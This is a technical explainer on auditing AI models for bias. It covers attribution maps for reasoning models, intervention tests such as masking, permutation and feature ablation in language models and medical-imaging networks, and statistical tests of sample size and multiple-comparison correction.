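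The score was designed for English, where most words are single units for a language model. Filipino words are often longer and combine several meaningful parts. *Nakikipagtalik* ("having sex with someone") has five, and each may get its own score. Gamboa and colleagues average these into one score per word but, as with the mean-based gradient scores, opposite values such as −0.10 and +0.10 can cancel out.

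The four models tested chose the more stereotypical sentence in 51% to 72% of the 204 pairs. The standard error is about 3.5 points, so the lowest figure is compatible with no bias. The words that pushed the models towards stereotypes mostly referred to people, objects and relationships, while earlier work on English had found mostly actions, such as crimes, sexual behaviour and helping. This difference may come from the test sentences as much as from the languages, because the Filipino set was adapted to Philippine culture. The researchers also machine-translated the words into English before sorting them into topics, which could have changed some of the categories.

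### Models that reason before answering

Wang and colleagues excluded reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They found that attribution methods traced such a model's answer mainly to those steps rather than to the comment. An identity word could then have a low score even if it had shaped the reasoning. Suppose a model reads a comment about Muslims, writes "this is probably a threat" and answers "toxic". The answer depends directly on the model's sentence about a threat, which may in turn depend on the word "Muslims".

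Newer methods follow such chains backwards. If the attribution of the answer to the sentence about a threat is 0.7, that of the sentence to "Muslims" is 0.5, and the direct attribution of the answer to "Muslims" is 0.02, the total for the word is

$$0.02 + 0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.37.$$

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) describes a mathematics problem in which direct attribution missed two sentences with essential information, but tracing through the steps recovered them. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) extends the approach to models that reason about images. *Tokengeist* (2026) reports that in conversations between users and AI agents, tracing raised the share of original sources found from 18% to 87% on one benchmark.

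Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, treat the reasoning and the answer as one response. They keep the text of the response fixed, mask the words of the prompt and measure how much less probable the response becomes:

$$\Delta F = \sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x_0, y_{<t}),$$

where $x$ is the original prompt, $x_0$ is the masked prompt, and $y_t$ is the word or part of a word at position $t$ in the response. The method divides $\Delta F$ among the masked words with signed scores that add up to the total. On Qwen3-8B, it scored best of seven methods on a deletion test in 10 of 13 tasks, which included retrieving facts and solving mathematics problems. None of the tasks concerned bias.

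Scoring prompt words against a fixed response could mislead a bias audit. If the model writes "the author is Muslim, but that is irrelevant", the word "Muslim" in the prompt gets a high score because it makes its own repetition more probable, even if the answer doesn't depend on it. Scoring only the answer avoids this, but the reasoning text still stays the same when the prompt changes, so the score misses any effect the identity word had on the reasoning. A counterfactual swap can include both that effect and the word's direct effect on the answer. The auditor changes the group named in the prompt, lets the model write new reasoning several times for each version, and compares the answers.

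Attribution maps of a model's reasoning may be hard to interpret. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026), the highest scores fell mostly on spaces, punctuation and words from the question, and rarely on words such as "analyze" that convey the argument.

Checking a model's written reasoning for prejudiced remarks is not a reliable way to detect biased answers. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026) found that some gender-biased answers followed logically correct reasoning, while others contradicted the reasoning before them. In *BiasTrace*, Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label behaviours in about 125,000 pieces of reasoning by two Qwen3 models, which had answered questions designed to elicit stereotypes. Only 0.72% of the answers were both wrong and stereotypical. The strongest predictor of such an answer was overthinking,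 meaning repeatedly doubting or revisiting the same options. Unsupported assumptions about a group were not a significant predictor overall, though they mattered more when the question lacked the information needed to answer it.

These are correlations, and difficult questions may cause both the overthinking and the wrong answers. Ramineni and colleagues used the behaviours to write instructions for a language model that judges reasoning. On GPT-OSS-120B, which was not part of the analysis, the judge's verdicts correlated with biased answers at 0.08 to 0.41, compared with 0.01 to 0.19 for existing ways of scoring bias in reasoning.

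## Checking a map by changing the input or the model

An attribution map implies a hypothesis about cause: if the highlighted evidence were different, the output would change. An auditor can test this by changing the evidence and measuring the output again. The counterfactual swap of identity words is one such intervention, and experiments with planted signals use others. Most inputs have no simple swap, which leaves four main options:

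- hide the highlighted region and run the same model on the altered input
- permute a feature, which means shuffling its values so that each person gets somebody else's
- retrain the model without the feature
- suppress an internal component, such as a neuron, and run the altered model on the original inputs

If accuracy falls after an intervention, the model probably used the evidence, perhaps legitimately. A bias audit also has to measure how the intervention changes the gap between groups. Take the lender's model $f(x) = 10 + 2x_1 - 3x_2 + 4x_3$, with two groups of equal size and the same average incomes and missed payments as before. Permuting a column gives both groups the same average value in it, with these effects on the mean scores:

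| Permuted column | Group A | Group B | Gap (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5 | 15.5 | 1 |
| Income | 15.5 | 16.5 | −1 |
| Missed payments | 15 | 17 | −2 |
| Group | 18.5 | 13.5 | 5 |

Permuting the group column removes the model's direct use of group membership. This makes the gap five times as large, because the column had been offsetting differences in income and missed payments. Permuting income reverses the gap without changing its size, so a measure that ignores direction would show no effect.

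### Hiding the highlighted region

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, a task radiologists generally believe is almost impossible. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network scores a random member of a group higher for that group than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5. The networks reached 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms. Obvious physical differences did not explain this, since body-mass index alone gave 0.55 and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build gave at most 0.65.

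The researchers used Grad-CAM to look for the source of the signal. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), a preprint of the study, reports that radiologists found no consistent pattern in the maps. The researchers then covered the highlighted part of each chest X-ray with a rectangle and retested the same network. In the preprint, AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.79 for Black and white patients and from 0.93 to 0.88 for Asian patients. The published version reports only that AUC stayed at 0.67 or above.

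The highlighted regions therefore seem to have contributed, but a lot of information about race remained elsewhere in the picture. The AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.79, or from 0.44 above chance to 0.29 above it, so the network kept about two thirds of its advantage over guessing. Covering random rectangles of the same size would show how much of the drop came from hiding the highlighted content and how much from having any rectangle in the picture.

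Banerjee and colleagues also divided each X-ray into nine equal patches and trained new networks. With any one patch blacked out, AUC for white patients was 0.90 or 0.91. With only one patch, enlarged to full size, it was:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Middle | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Bottom | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Gichoya and colleagues write that one ninth of the image was almost as good as the whole in most cases. The preprint's figures support this for the top row but not the bottom one.

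The signal was also present at more than one level of detail. Networks still performed well after a filter removed the broad shapes and left only fine texture, even though the radiologists could not tell that the filtered images were X-rays. With images of only 4 by 4 pixels, the networks still reached AUCs of 0.63 to 0.66.

### Why a spread-out signal defeats a heatmap

When many regions carry the same kind of information, a network can lose any one of them and still do well. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve of equal width, the AUC is $\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $z$ measures how far apart the groups' scores are. For independent clues combined in the best way, the squares add up:

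$$z^2 = z_1^2 + z_2^2 + \dots + z_9^2.$$

Suppose nine independent, equally informative patches together give an AUC of 0.94. Each patch alone would then give 0.70, and removing one would lower the total only to 0.93. The real patches contain overlapping information, so removing one matters even less. If the nine in the table were independent, together they would give an AUC above 0.99, but the network that saw whole images reached 0.94.

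A heatmap can make a signal spread across the image look local. Software usually rescales a map so that its highest value is the brightest, however small that value is. If one patch receives 12% of the attribution and the other eight receive 11% each, the rescaled map can show a single bright patch on a dark background. An auditor who hides that patch leaves 88% of the evidence in place. A map also can't locate a signal in the texture of the whole image, because that signal has no single location.

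The study does not show that diagnostic models use race. Banerjee and colleagues froze a network trained to detect disease and trained only a new final layer, which predicted race with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.86. The information was available inside the network, but the original final layer may not have used it. Gichoya and colleagues acknowledge that they established no new disparities in performance, but also write that models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different outcomes. To test that, they would have to remove the racial information from a diagnostic model and measure whether the gap in its errors between racial groups shrinks.

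Other kinds of scan may carry a weaker signal of race. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that networks predicted age and sex well from ultrasound videos of the heart. They predicted race less accurately, and those predictions did not transfer well between institutions. The experiments suggested that the networks inferred race from known confounders, which are characteristics that are more common in some racial groups than in others.

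### Permuting or removing a feature

With tabular data, an auditor can remove a whole column and measure the effect on fairness directly. Little, Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Feature Importance Scores via Feature Occlusion and Permutation*, define two scores for this. Let $h$ be a measure of bias such as the demographic parity difference, $y$ the true outcomes and $z$ the protected attribute. The permutation score of feature $j$ is

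$$\rho_{\text{perm}}(j) = h\bigl(y, f_{\pi(j)}(X_{\pi(j)}), z\bigr) - h\bigl(y, f(X), z\bigr),$$

where $X_{\pi(j)}$ is the data with column $j$ shuffled and $f_{\pi(j)}$ is a model trained on those shuffled data. The occlusion score deletes the column instead:

$$\rho_{\text{occl}}(j) = h\bigl(y, f_{-j}(X_{-j}), z\bigr) - h\bigl(y, f(X), z\bigr).$$

A negative score means the model is less biased without the feature. If a model's approval gap is 15 points with marital status and 11 points without it, marital status scores −4 points. Both scores compare separately trained models, whereas ordinary permutation importance shuffles a column and reruns the original model.

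Scoring every feature this way takes one new model per feature. Little and colleagues propose a shortcut for the occlusion score:

1. Draw a random "minipatch" of the data, containing a fraction of the people and a fraction of the features.
2. Train a small model on it and measure the model's bias on people left out of the minipatch.
3. Repeat this $K$ times and average the bias over all the models, which gives $\hat{b}$.
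4. For each feature $j$, average the bias over only the models that did not have it, which gives $\hat{b}_{-j}$.
5. The score is $\hat{b}_{-j} - \hat{b}$.

The researchers used 2,000 minipatches, each with a fifth of the people and a fifth of the features. About 20% of the models therefore have any given feature and 80% do not. If $\hat{b}_{+j}$ is the average bias of the models that have it,

$$\hat{b}_{-j} - \hat{b} = \hat{b}_{-j} - (0.2\,\hat{b}_{+j} + 0.8\,\hat{b}_{-j}) = 0.2\,(\hat{b}_{-j} - \hat{b}_{+j}).$$

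The score is only a fifth of the difference that the feature makes to a small model, so it does not measure the effect of deleting the column from the full model. The shortcut also saves only a modest amount of work. Each minipatch contains 4% of the table, so 2,000 of them add up to 80 full tables, while retraining for each of the 96 features in the census data below would take 97 full models.

Little and colleagues first tested the scores on simulated data with ten features. Five affected the outcome, and two of those five also differed between the groups. Both scores were strongly negative for those two, as they should be. This was an easy case, because the correlation between the two features was only about 0.14.

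On census data for 45,222 people, with gender as the protected attribute, the occlusion score was most negative for "Relationship: Husband", which almost reveals a person's gender. Weekly working hours also increased bias, but removing them would reduce accuracy. On a German dataset of 1,000 borrowers, loan duration and credit amount helped accuracy without making the model less fair. These rankings are plausible, but nobody knows the correct ranking for either dataset. Deleting the top-ranked columns from a full model and measuring the new gap would be a stronger test.

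### Saliency before and after debiasing

Images have no columns to delete, so researchers change the model and check whether both the maps and the errors change. Sztukiewicz and colleagues used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, to train a ResNet-50 network to recognise smiling. They selected training images so that smiling was correlated with wearing a necktie, which is much more common among men. They varied this correlation from 0 to 0.8 in the training set and kept it at 0 in the test set. They repeated the experiment with hats.

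They drew a rectangle $R$ around the usual position of the tie and compared the attribution $p^{\text{v}}_{ij}$ of each pixel in the original network with its attribution $p^{\text{d}}_{ij}$ after debiasing. One measure is the share of the image's total attribution that falls inside the rectangle. Two others are the average fall in attribution inside the rectangle and the share of its pixels where attribution fell:

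$$\mathrm{ADR} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{(i,j) \in R}\bigl(p^{\text{v}}_{ij} - p^{\text{d}}_{ij}\bigr), \qquad \mathrm{DIF} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{(i,j) \in R}\mathbf{1}\bigl[p^{\text{d}}_{ij} < p^{\text{v}}_{ij}\bigr].$$

A fourth measure is whether the average fall across images is statistically significant at the 1% level. To assess fairness, the researchers calculated the gaps in true positive rate and false positive rate between people with and without a tie, and took the larger one.

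They compared three kinds of debiasing. The first only moves the cut-off for calling a face "smiling". The second, adversarial fine-tuning, trains the network further with fairness as a goal. The third, a family of methods called ClArC, was designed to remove artifacts such as watermarks. It finds the direction in the network's activations that corresponds to a concept, here the tie, and intervenes along it.

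Most methods reduced the gap in error rates. A form of adversarial fine-tuning worked best, and it also moved attribution out of the rectangle. The two ClArC methods were not designed for fairness, but they also reduced the gap, with some loss of accuracy. In maps averaged over 128 images, they shifted attribution away from the tie more visibly than the other methods. The paper charts these results without exact values, on scales from 0 to 0.5 for the gap and from 0.75 to 0.90 for accuracy.

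Sztukiewicz and colleagues conclude that debiasing moves saliency away from the protected attribute and, conversely, that removing the attribute's influence improves fairness. The ClArC results are the better evidence of a causal link, because the researchers intervened on the attribute's influence and the fairness gap shrank. But moving the decision threshold left the saliency maps unchanged, so an unchanged map does not show that a remedy failed to reduce the gap.

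Some of the measures are also easy to misread. Random noise alone would lower attribution at about half of a map's pixels, so a DIF of 0.5 is no evidence of improvement. The signed formula for ADR mishandles negative attributions. For smiling people with ties, the original network treated the tie as strong evidence against a smile. If a pixel's attribution goes from −0.3 to 0, the network has stopped relying on it, but the formula gives −0.3, which counts as a failure. Using absolute values would avoid this.

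### Suppressing features inside a language model

In language models, researchers can switch off internal components linked to bias and test what else changes. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, did this in Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, to try to remove stereotypes about professions while keeping the model's ability to recognise which names are common in which groups.

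They used sparse autoencoders, which re-express a model's activations as a large set of features, few of them active at once. They chose up to 100 features per layer in two ways. The attribution method used Integrated Gradients to estimate how much each feature $f$ affected the probability of the model's answer $y$:

$$\mathrm{IE}(f) = \log p(y \mid f) - \log p\bigl(y \mid \mathrm{do}(f = 0)\bigr),$$

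where $\mathrm{do}(f = 0)$ means setting the feature to zero. The correlation method picked features whose activity rose or fell with a group label. The researchers then set the chosen features to zero and asked the model to assign a race, gender or level of education to each of 41 professions.

They measured bias by the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model's answers $P$ from a reference distribution $R$:

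$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, R) = \sum_c P(c)\log\frac{P(c)}{R(c)}.$$

For race and gender, the reference was an even split. For education, it was the actual distribution in each profession, from American labour statistics.

| Bias measured | Features chosen using | Method | Change in bias | Accuracy on names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Names | Attribution | −34.2% | 94.9% → 92.9% |
| Race | Names | Correlation | +23.6% | 94.9% → 95.2% |
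| Race | Professions | Attribution | −23.1% | 94.9% → 94.3% |
| Race | Professions | Correlation | +11.1% | 94.9% → 81.1% |
| Gender | Names | Attribution | −6.1% | 87.3% → 88.0% |
| Gender | Names | Correlation | −4.4% | 87.3% → 87.5% |
| Education | Professions | Attribution | +75.5% | – |
| Education | Professions | Correlation | −30.7% | – |

Removing features found by attribution reduced racial stereotypes with little loss of name recognition. The same approach backfired for education, because the altered model answered "bachelor's degree" for almost everything. Shan and Mueller call this "prior collapse". For counsellors, for example, the original model answered "master's" 75% of the time and "bachelor's" 25%, while the altered model answered "bachelor's" 86% of the time and "high school" 14%.

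Removing the race features made the answers more even for engineers and sheriffs but more skewed for janitors and carpenters, which the averages did not show. Removing features chosen by attribution also raised perplexity, a measure of how irregular the output text was, by 30% on average, compared with 4% for features chosen by correlation.

The success with race depended on the question's format. When the model had to write the race before the name or profession instead of after it, every ablation made racial bias worse and name recognition less accurate. An auditor who tested only one format could have approved an ablation that fails in the other.

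Shan and Mueller also tested the gender intervention on Winogender, a set of sentences in which a model must work out whom a pronoun refers to. On the 240 sentences that contradict a stereotype, accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.6% with features chosen by attribution and to 78.6% with features chosen by correlation. The similar results suggest that the method of choosing features mattered little here, and removing random features would show whether it mattered at all.

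### Fixing the values of neurons

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-directional Bias Attribution*, included such a random comparison. They worked on the neurons that feed a language model's last layer. Their method first finds words that lead the model to assume a particular group, such as "nurturing" for gender. It then scores each neuron in one of two ways. Forward-IG measures how much the neuron adds to the model's certainty about the group when it reads such a word:

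$$\text{Forward-IG}(h_j) = \bar{h}_j\int_0^1 \frac{\partial}{\partial h_j}\left[\frac{1}{H\bigl(p(d \mid \alpha\bar{h}_j)\bigr)}\right]d\alpha.$$

Here $\bar{h}_j$ is the neuron's normal value and $H$ is the entropy of the predicted groups $d$, which is low when the model is certain. Backward-IG reverses this by naming the group and measuring how much the neuron contributes to differences in the words the model then predicts. Finally, the researchers fix the highest-scoring neurons at a constant value.

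On WinoBias, where the model fills in a missing word such as "he" or "she", they measured the gap between the shares of stereotypical and anti-stereotypical answers, in percentage points:

| Neurons changed | Llama-3.1 (8B) | Llama-3.2 (3B) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3 | 91.4 |
| Chosen by Forward-IG | 5.1 | 18.7 |
| Random, same settings | 25.7 | 53.6 |
| Chosen by Backward-IG | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Random, same settings | 19.7 | 56.6 |

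Attribution clearly found better neurons than random selection did, but in Llama-3.2, changing random neurons also removed about 40% of the gap. Without that comparison, a reader would have credited attribution with the whole improvement. The random changes also made the model choose something other than the two offered answers 4% to 5% of the time, which it had never done before.

Damage can look like fairness because a model that answers at random has no stereotypes. Lin and colleagues prove a related limit. If an intervention changes the output by $\Delta y$, the change in bias $\Delta B$ satisfies

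$$|\Delta B| \le \bigl\|\nabla B(y_0 + \theta\,\Delta y)\bigr\|\,\|\Delta y\|$$

for some $\theta$ between 0 and 1, where $y_0$ is the original output. For a given sensitivity of the bias measure, a large reduction in bias requires a large change in output, although a large change does not guarantee any reduction.

Their tests on another benchmark, StereoSet, show the trade-off. Llama-3.1 originally preferred the stereotypical ending of a sentence about gender 77% of the time, where 50% would be neutral, and always preferred a meaningful ending to a nonsensical one. Fixing 10% of the neurons at 2 lowered the preference for stereotypical endings to 69%, and the model still always chose a meaningful ending. Fixing 40% at −2 lowered that preference to 46%, but the model then chose a meaningful ending only 71% of the time.

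A gap between groups can also narrow because the model gets worse for one of them. When Llama-3.1 predicted people's occupations from their biographies, Backward-IG reduced the gap in true positive rates between men and women from 6.1 to 1.4 points. Accuracy for men rose from 69.2% to 71.6%, while accuracy for women fell from 76.4% to 70.6%. An auditor therefore needs to see each group's results as well as the gap.

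### Limits of interventions

Permuted data can be as unnatural as masked images. Permuting the relationship column of the census data, for example, would label many women as husbands, and the model's response to those records may be poor evidence of how it treats real people. Setting an internal feature to zero can also produce a combination of activations that no real text would. Auditors can repeat the test with different replacements, such as a blurred region instead of a black one, or shuffle values only among similar people. If the gap changes by a similar amount each time, the result probably does not depend on the replacement.

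Correlated features can hide each other's effects. Suppose a lender's data contain a postcode score and a neighbourhood income score that are nearly identical, and the model adds the two together. If the auditor deletes one and retrains, the new model doubles the weight on the other. The gap stays the same, so each feature gets an occlusion score of zero, although deleting both might remove the gap entirely. Little and colleagues note this weakness of the permutation score and suggest permuting correlated features together, which requires the auditor to know which features are correlated. Minipatches help somewhat, because a model that lacks one of the two features usually lacks the other.

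Retraining tests a new model instead of the one under audit. For example, the networks trained on a single patch of an X-ray show that the patch contains information about race, but not that a network trained on whole images used it.

Two training runs can also differ by chance. If the approval gap varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference in gap between one model trained with a feature and one trained without it has a standard error of about 2.1 points. A two-point fall after deleting the feature could then easily be noise. Training ten models of each kind and comparing their average gaps would reduce the standard error to about 0.7 points.

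## Statistical tests for differences between maps

Two groups' attribution maps will almost never match exactly, even if a model treats the groups alike, because the groups contain different people. A statistical test estimates the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. Researchers usually call a difference significant if this probability, the p-value, is below 0.05. This threshold keeps the false positive rate at 5% only if the auditor chose what to compare before seeing the maps.

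### A confirmatory test, step by step

Suppose an exploratory sample suggests that a classifier of doctors and nurses highlights the face more often for women than for men. A confirmatory test of this hypothesis has seven steps:

1. Fix the region. "Face" might mean the area from hairline to chin, as marked by face-detection software. The auditor also fixes the attribution method, the baseline and the output to explain. The output must be the same for everyone, because a map for "doctor" and a map for "nurse" can differ even on one photograph.
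2. Fix the coding rule. For example, a map counts as highlighting the face if at least 30% of its attribution falls inside that area.
3. Fix the measure and the test. Here the measure is the difference between women and men in the share of maps that count.
4. Use photographs that were in neither the training data nor the exploratory sample.
5. Sample by group and outcome, so that there are enough female doctors, male doctors, female nurses and male nurses, including ones the classifier gets wrong.
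6. Treat each person, not each image, as one observation.
7. Report the size of the difference with a 95% interval, whatever the p-value.

Tong and Kagal devised three measures of bias from counts of maps they had already made, rather than choosing one measure in advance. The difference in error rates among biased-looking maps followed the accuracy gap much better than the other two measures did. But with three measures and only five classifiers, one measure may fit well by luck, so their result is a hypothesis to test on new photographs.

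Counting images instead of people makes a result look more certain than it is. If each of 500 patients contributes a photograph of both eyes, and the scores of a patient's two maps have a correlation of 0.6, the 1,000 images provide only as much information as $1000/(1 + 0.6) = 625$ independent ones. Djoumessi and Berens kept each patient's images together when they split the data for training and testing, but they averaged their consistency score over images. The same problem occurs with text. Talukdar and colleagues compared groups using 27,566 entries from a collection of 20,148 posts, so some posts must have counted more than once.

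Ahmadi, Armstrong and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning-based MRI analysis reveals Lewy body co-pathology accelerates brain aging*, kept exploration and testing largely separate. They trained a network to estimate age from brain scans and applied it to 803 people with cognitive impairment, grouped by signs of Alzheimer's disease and of Lewy bodies, which are clumps of protein in nerve cells. Their main comparison of the groups' estimated ages gave each person the same total weight, regardless of how many scans they had. They used differences between the groups' saliency maps, along with earlier studies, only to choose brain regions. They then measured the volume of those regions with separate software and reported effect sizes with intervals. The maps and the volumes came from the same people, however, so the volumes were not entirely new data.

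### Shuffling the group labels

A permutation test can provide a p-value for almost any measure, including one with no standard formula. If group membership makes no difference, exchanging people's group labels should change the result only by chance. For a similarity score $S$ between two groups' average maps, the test works as follows:

1. Compute $S$ with the real group labels.
2. Sort people into strata with the same outcome or severity, such as all patients whose worse eye has grade 1 disease.
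3. Within each stratum, shuffle the group labels among people. Keep each person's images together and each group's size in the stratum unchanged.
4. Compute the score again with the shuffled labels, and call it $S^*$.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, for example $B = 9{,}999$.
6. Calculate the share of scores that are as low as the real one, counting the real one itself:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : S^*_b \le S\}}{B + 1}.$$

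The strata prevent a difference in disease rates from being mistaken for a difference in the model's behaviour. In the earlier example, lesion-like regions received 47% of the weight in maps for patients of Indian origin and 30% for Asian patients, only because more of the Indian-origin patients' eyes were diseased. Shuffling group labels across all patients would even out the disease rates between groups, so the observed difference would appear significant. Shuffling within strata preserves each group's disease rate, so the 17-point difference appears in the shuffled data too.

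The shuffled scores also provide the baseline that the Explanation Consistency Score lacks. With Score-CAM, Asian patients had an average score of 0.89. That would be typical of chance if most shuffled scores fell between 0.87 and 0.91, but strong evidence that the maps differ if none fell below 0.97.

This baseline depends on group size. Suppose, as an extreme case, that every map highlights one of 256 cells at random, regardless of the patient. The expected score is about 0.98 for two groups of 5,000 patients but only about 0.17 for two groups of 48, although the model treats everyone alike. Real maps overlap more, so the effect would be smaller, but a fixed standard such as "above 0.9 is consistent" would still be harder for small groups to meet.

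Permutation also helps when a measure compares only the most extreme groups. Talukdar and colleagues report the gap between the best and worst of eight groups, which will be above zero even if all eight are truly equal. If each group's average had a standard error of 0.01, chance alone would produce an average gap of 0.028. A permutation test accounts for this if it finds the best and worst groups again after every shuffle.

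A permutation test does not show whether a difference comes from the model or from something else, such as image quality. It can also miss real differences if the measure is insensitive. A test's power is the probability that it detects a difference of a given size. In simulations with 500 people, *FairTree* (2026) found that a permutation test for differences in a model's errors had low power whether the smaller group made up 10% or 50% of the sample. A fluctuation test still had high power when the smaller group made up 20%.

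### How many maps a test needs

Tong and Kagal found 38 biased-looking maps out of 200 for the classifier they had trained only on male doctors and female nurses, and 32 out of 200 for the balanced one. The combined rate is 70 out of 400, or 17.5%, so the test statistic is

$$z = \frac{0.19 - 0.16}{\sqrt{0.175 \times 0.825 \times (1/200 + 1/200)}} = \frac{0.03}{0.038} \approx 0.79,$$

which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.43. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −4 to +10 percentage points. The counts are compatible with no difference, and also with a rate that is 10 points higher for the biased classifier.

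Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for planning such comparisons. With equal samples, a 5% significance level and 80% power, the number of maps per classifier is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1 - p_1) + p_2(1 - p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} = \frac{7.85 \times 0.288}{0.03^2} \approx 2{,}500.$$

If the true rates are 19% and 16%, the auditor would have to read about 5,000 maps in total. With 200 per classifier, the power is only about 12%.

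Measuring accuracy would take far less work. The biased classifier was right for 79.3% of the people its bias favoured (male doctors and female nurses) and 59.9% of the others. By the same formula, 85 labelled photographs from each group would be enough to detect that gap with 80% power. This test would also not require a balanced classifier for comparison.

An auditor comparing two classifiers can save work by applying both to the same photographs. The comparison then depends on the photographs for which only one classifier's map looks biased. If the biased classifier had six such photographs and the balanced one had none, the exact p-value would be $2 \times 0.5^6 = 0.03$. With counts of 10 and 4, the difference would still be six, but the p-value would be 0.18. Tong and Kagal's published totals do not show how often the two classifiers' maps disagreed.

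For unequal groups, Singh and colleagues recommend sampling each group in proportion to its standard deviation, not its size. If a pattern appears in 50% of one group's maps and 10% of the other's, the standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.3, so the first group should supply five eighths of the sample.

Measures that apply to only some people need larger samples. The true positive rate, for example, uses only people with the favourable outcome or the disease. If one patient in six is ill, an auditor sampling at random needs about six patients for every ill one. For an income model, Singh and colleagues calculated that testing for a gap in true positive rates took about 1.6 times as many people as testing for a gap in approval rates.

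Many audits have far fewer subjects than they need. In simulations for *KAISEN* (2026), a tool for auditing clinical risk models, 8,000 patients per group gave 73% power (rounded to 80% in the paper's text) to detect a five-point gap in error rates. The median subgroup in the tool's benchmark had 308 patients, and the smallest, Black patients without insurance, had 30.

Some groups are too small for any result to be significant. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calculates the minimum group size for approval decisions. If a model rejects 90% of all applicants, a group needs at least 35 members, all of them rejected, before an auditor can conclude that the model disadvantages it. The same arithmetic applies to maps. If 90% of all maps highlight the face, a group with 20 maps cannot have a significantly higher rate, because 20 out of 20 would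 happen by chance 12% of the time.

### Correcting for many comparisons

The more differences an auditor tests, the more false alarms to expect. For Tong and Kagal's classifier trained only on male doctors and female nurses, for example, seven of the eight biased-looking maps of female doctors came from errors, compared with three of the ten for male doctors. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, takes the total of ten errors among these 18 maps as given. Of the 43,758 ways to choose which ten maps are errors, 1,086 are at least as unlikely as the observed split between the sexes, so

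$$p = \frac{1{,}086}{43{,}758} \approx 0.025.$$

The result would be significant if the auditor had chosen this comparison in advance. But four subgroups form six pairs, and an auditor who searched all six for a large difference has to correct for the number of comparisons. Two kinds of correction are common. Family-wise control limits the chance of any false alarm to 5%, while false discovery control allows more false alarms but limits their expected share of the significant results to 5%.

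The Bonferroni correction is the simplest form of family-wise control and divides 0.05 by the number of tests. Holm's method gives the same guarantee with more power. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares them with 0.05/6, 0.05/5 and so on, and stops at the first failure. The Benjamini–Hochberg method controls false discoveries by finding the largest p-value that is no greater than its rank times 0.05/6. It accepts that result and all those with smaller p-values. For the six pairs, the results and limits are:

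| Comparison | Errors among biased-looking maps | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female doctors, female nurses | 7/8, 1/9 | 0.0034 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| Male nurses, female nurses | 8/11, 1/9 | 0.0098 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
| Female doctors, male doctors | 7/8, 3/10 | 0.0248 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
| Male nurses, male doctors | 8/11, 3/10 | 0.086 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
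| Male doctors, female nurses | 3/10, 1/9 | 0.58 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
| Female doctors, male nurses | 7/8, 8/11 | 0.60 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

One difference remains significant after Bonferroni correction, two after Holm and three after Benjamini–Hochberg. The comparison between female and male doctors fails both family-wise corrections and only narrowly passes the false discovery limit. The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee also assumes that the tests are independent or related in certain ways, and these six share subgroups. The results support the conclusion that errors were more common for women who were doctors than for women who were nurses, which fits a classifier that tends to label women as nurses.

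Such small counts also leave the size of the difference uncertain. The gap between female and male doctors is 57.5 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 12 to 79. For small groups, Ferrara and colleagues use a Bayesian estimate that initially treats all rates as equally likely. This pulls the two rates towards 50%, to 80% and 33%, and reduces the gap to 47 points.

A map 224 pixels wide and high has 50,176 pixels, so testing each at the 5% level would give about 2,500 false positives if the groups did not differ. The Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below one in a million at every pixel, which is stricter than necessary because neighbouring pixels tend to be correlated. A permutation test can account for this correlation. After each shuffle of the group labels, the auditor records the largest difference anywhere on the map. Observed differences that exceed 95% of these maxima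 are significant at the 5% level, with control of the family-wise error rate. The Benjamini–Hochberg method would find more pixels, but it is better suited to finding regions to investigate than to supporting a claim about a particular region.

### Brain maps in Parkinson's disease

*Explainable 3D vision transformer framework for detecting brain anomalies in neuropsychiatric subtypes* (Jiménez-Farfán, Constantine-Macias and colleagues, 2026) applied family-wise error control to whole maps. The study included 364 people with Parkinson's disease, of whom 49 had apathy, 64 had problems with impulse control, 23 had both and 228 had neither. Auditors could compare protected groups in the same way as these clinical subgroups.

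The researchers trained a network to classify brain scans into the four groups and made maps with Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients. They smoothed the maps, adjusted for sex and head size, and tested for differences at every voxel, the three-dimensional equivalent of a pixel. After correction, the maps of each of the three smaller groups differed from those of the 228 patients with neither condition, mainly in frontal, temporal and cerebellar regions. The maps of the three smaller groups did not differ significantly from one another.

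This does not show that the three groups have the same maps, because comparisons between small groups have less power. At a single voxel, before any correction, comparing the 49 patients with apathy to the 228 with neither condition has 80% power to detect a difference of 0.44 standard deviations. Comparing the same 49 to the 23 with both conditions has 80% power only if the difference is at least 0.71 standard deviations. Family-wise correction raises both minimum differences.

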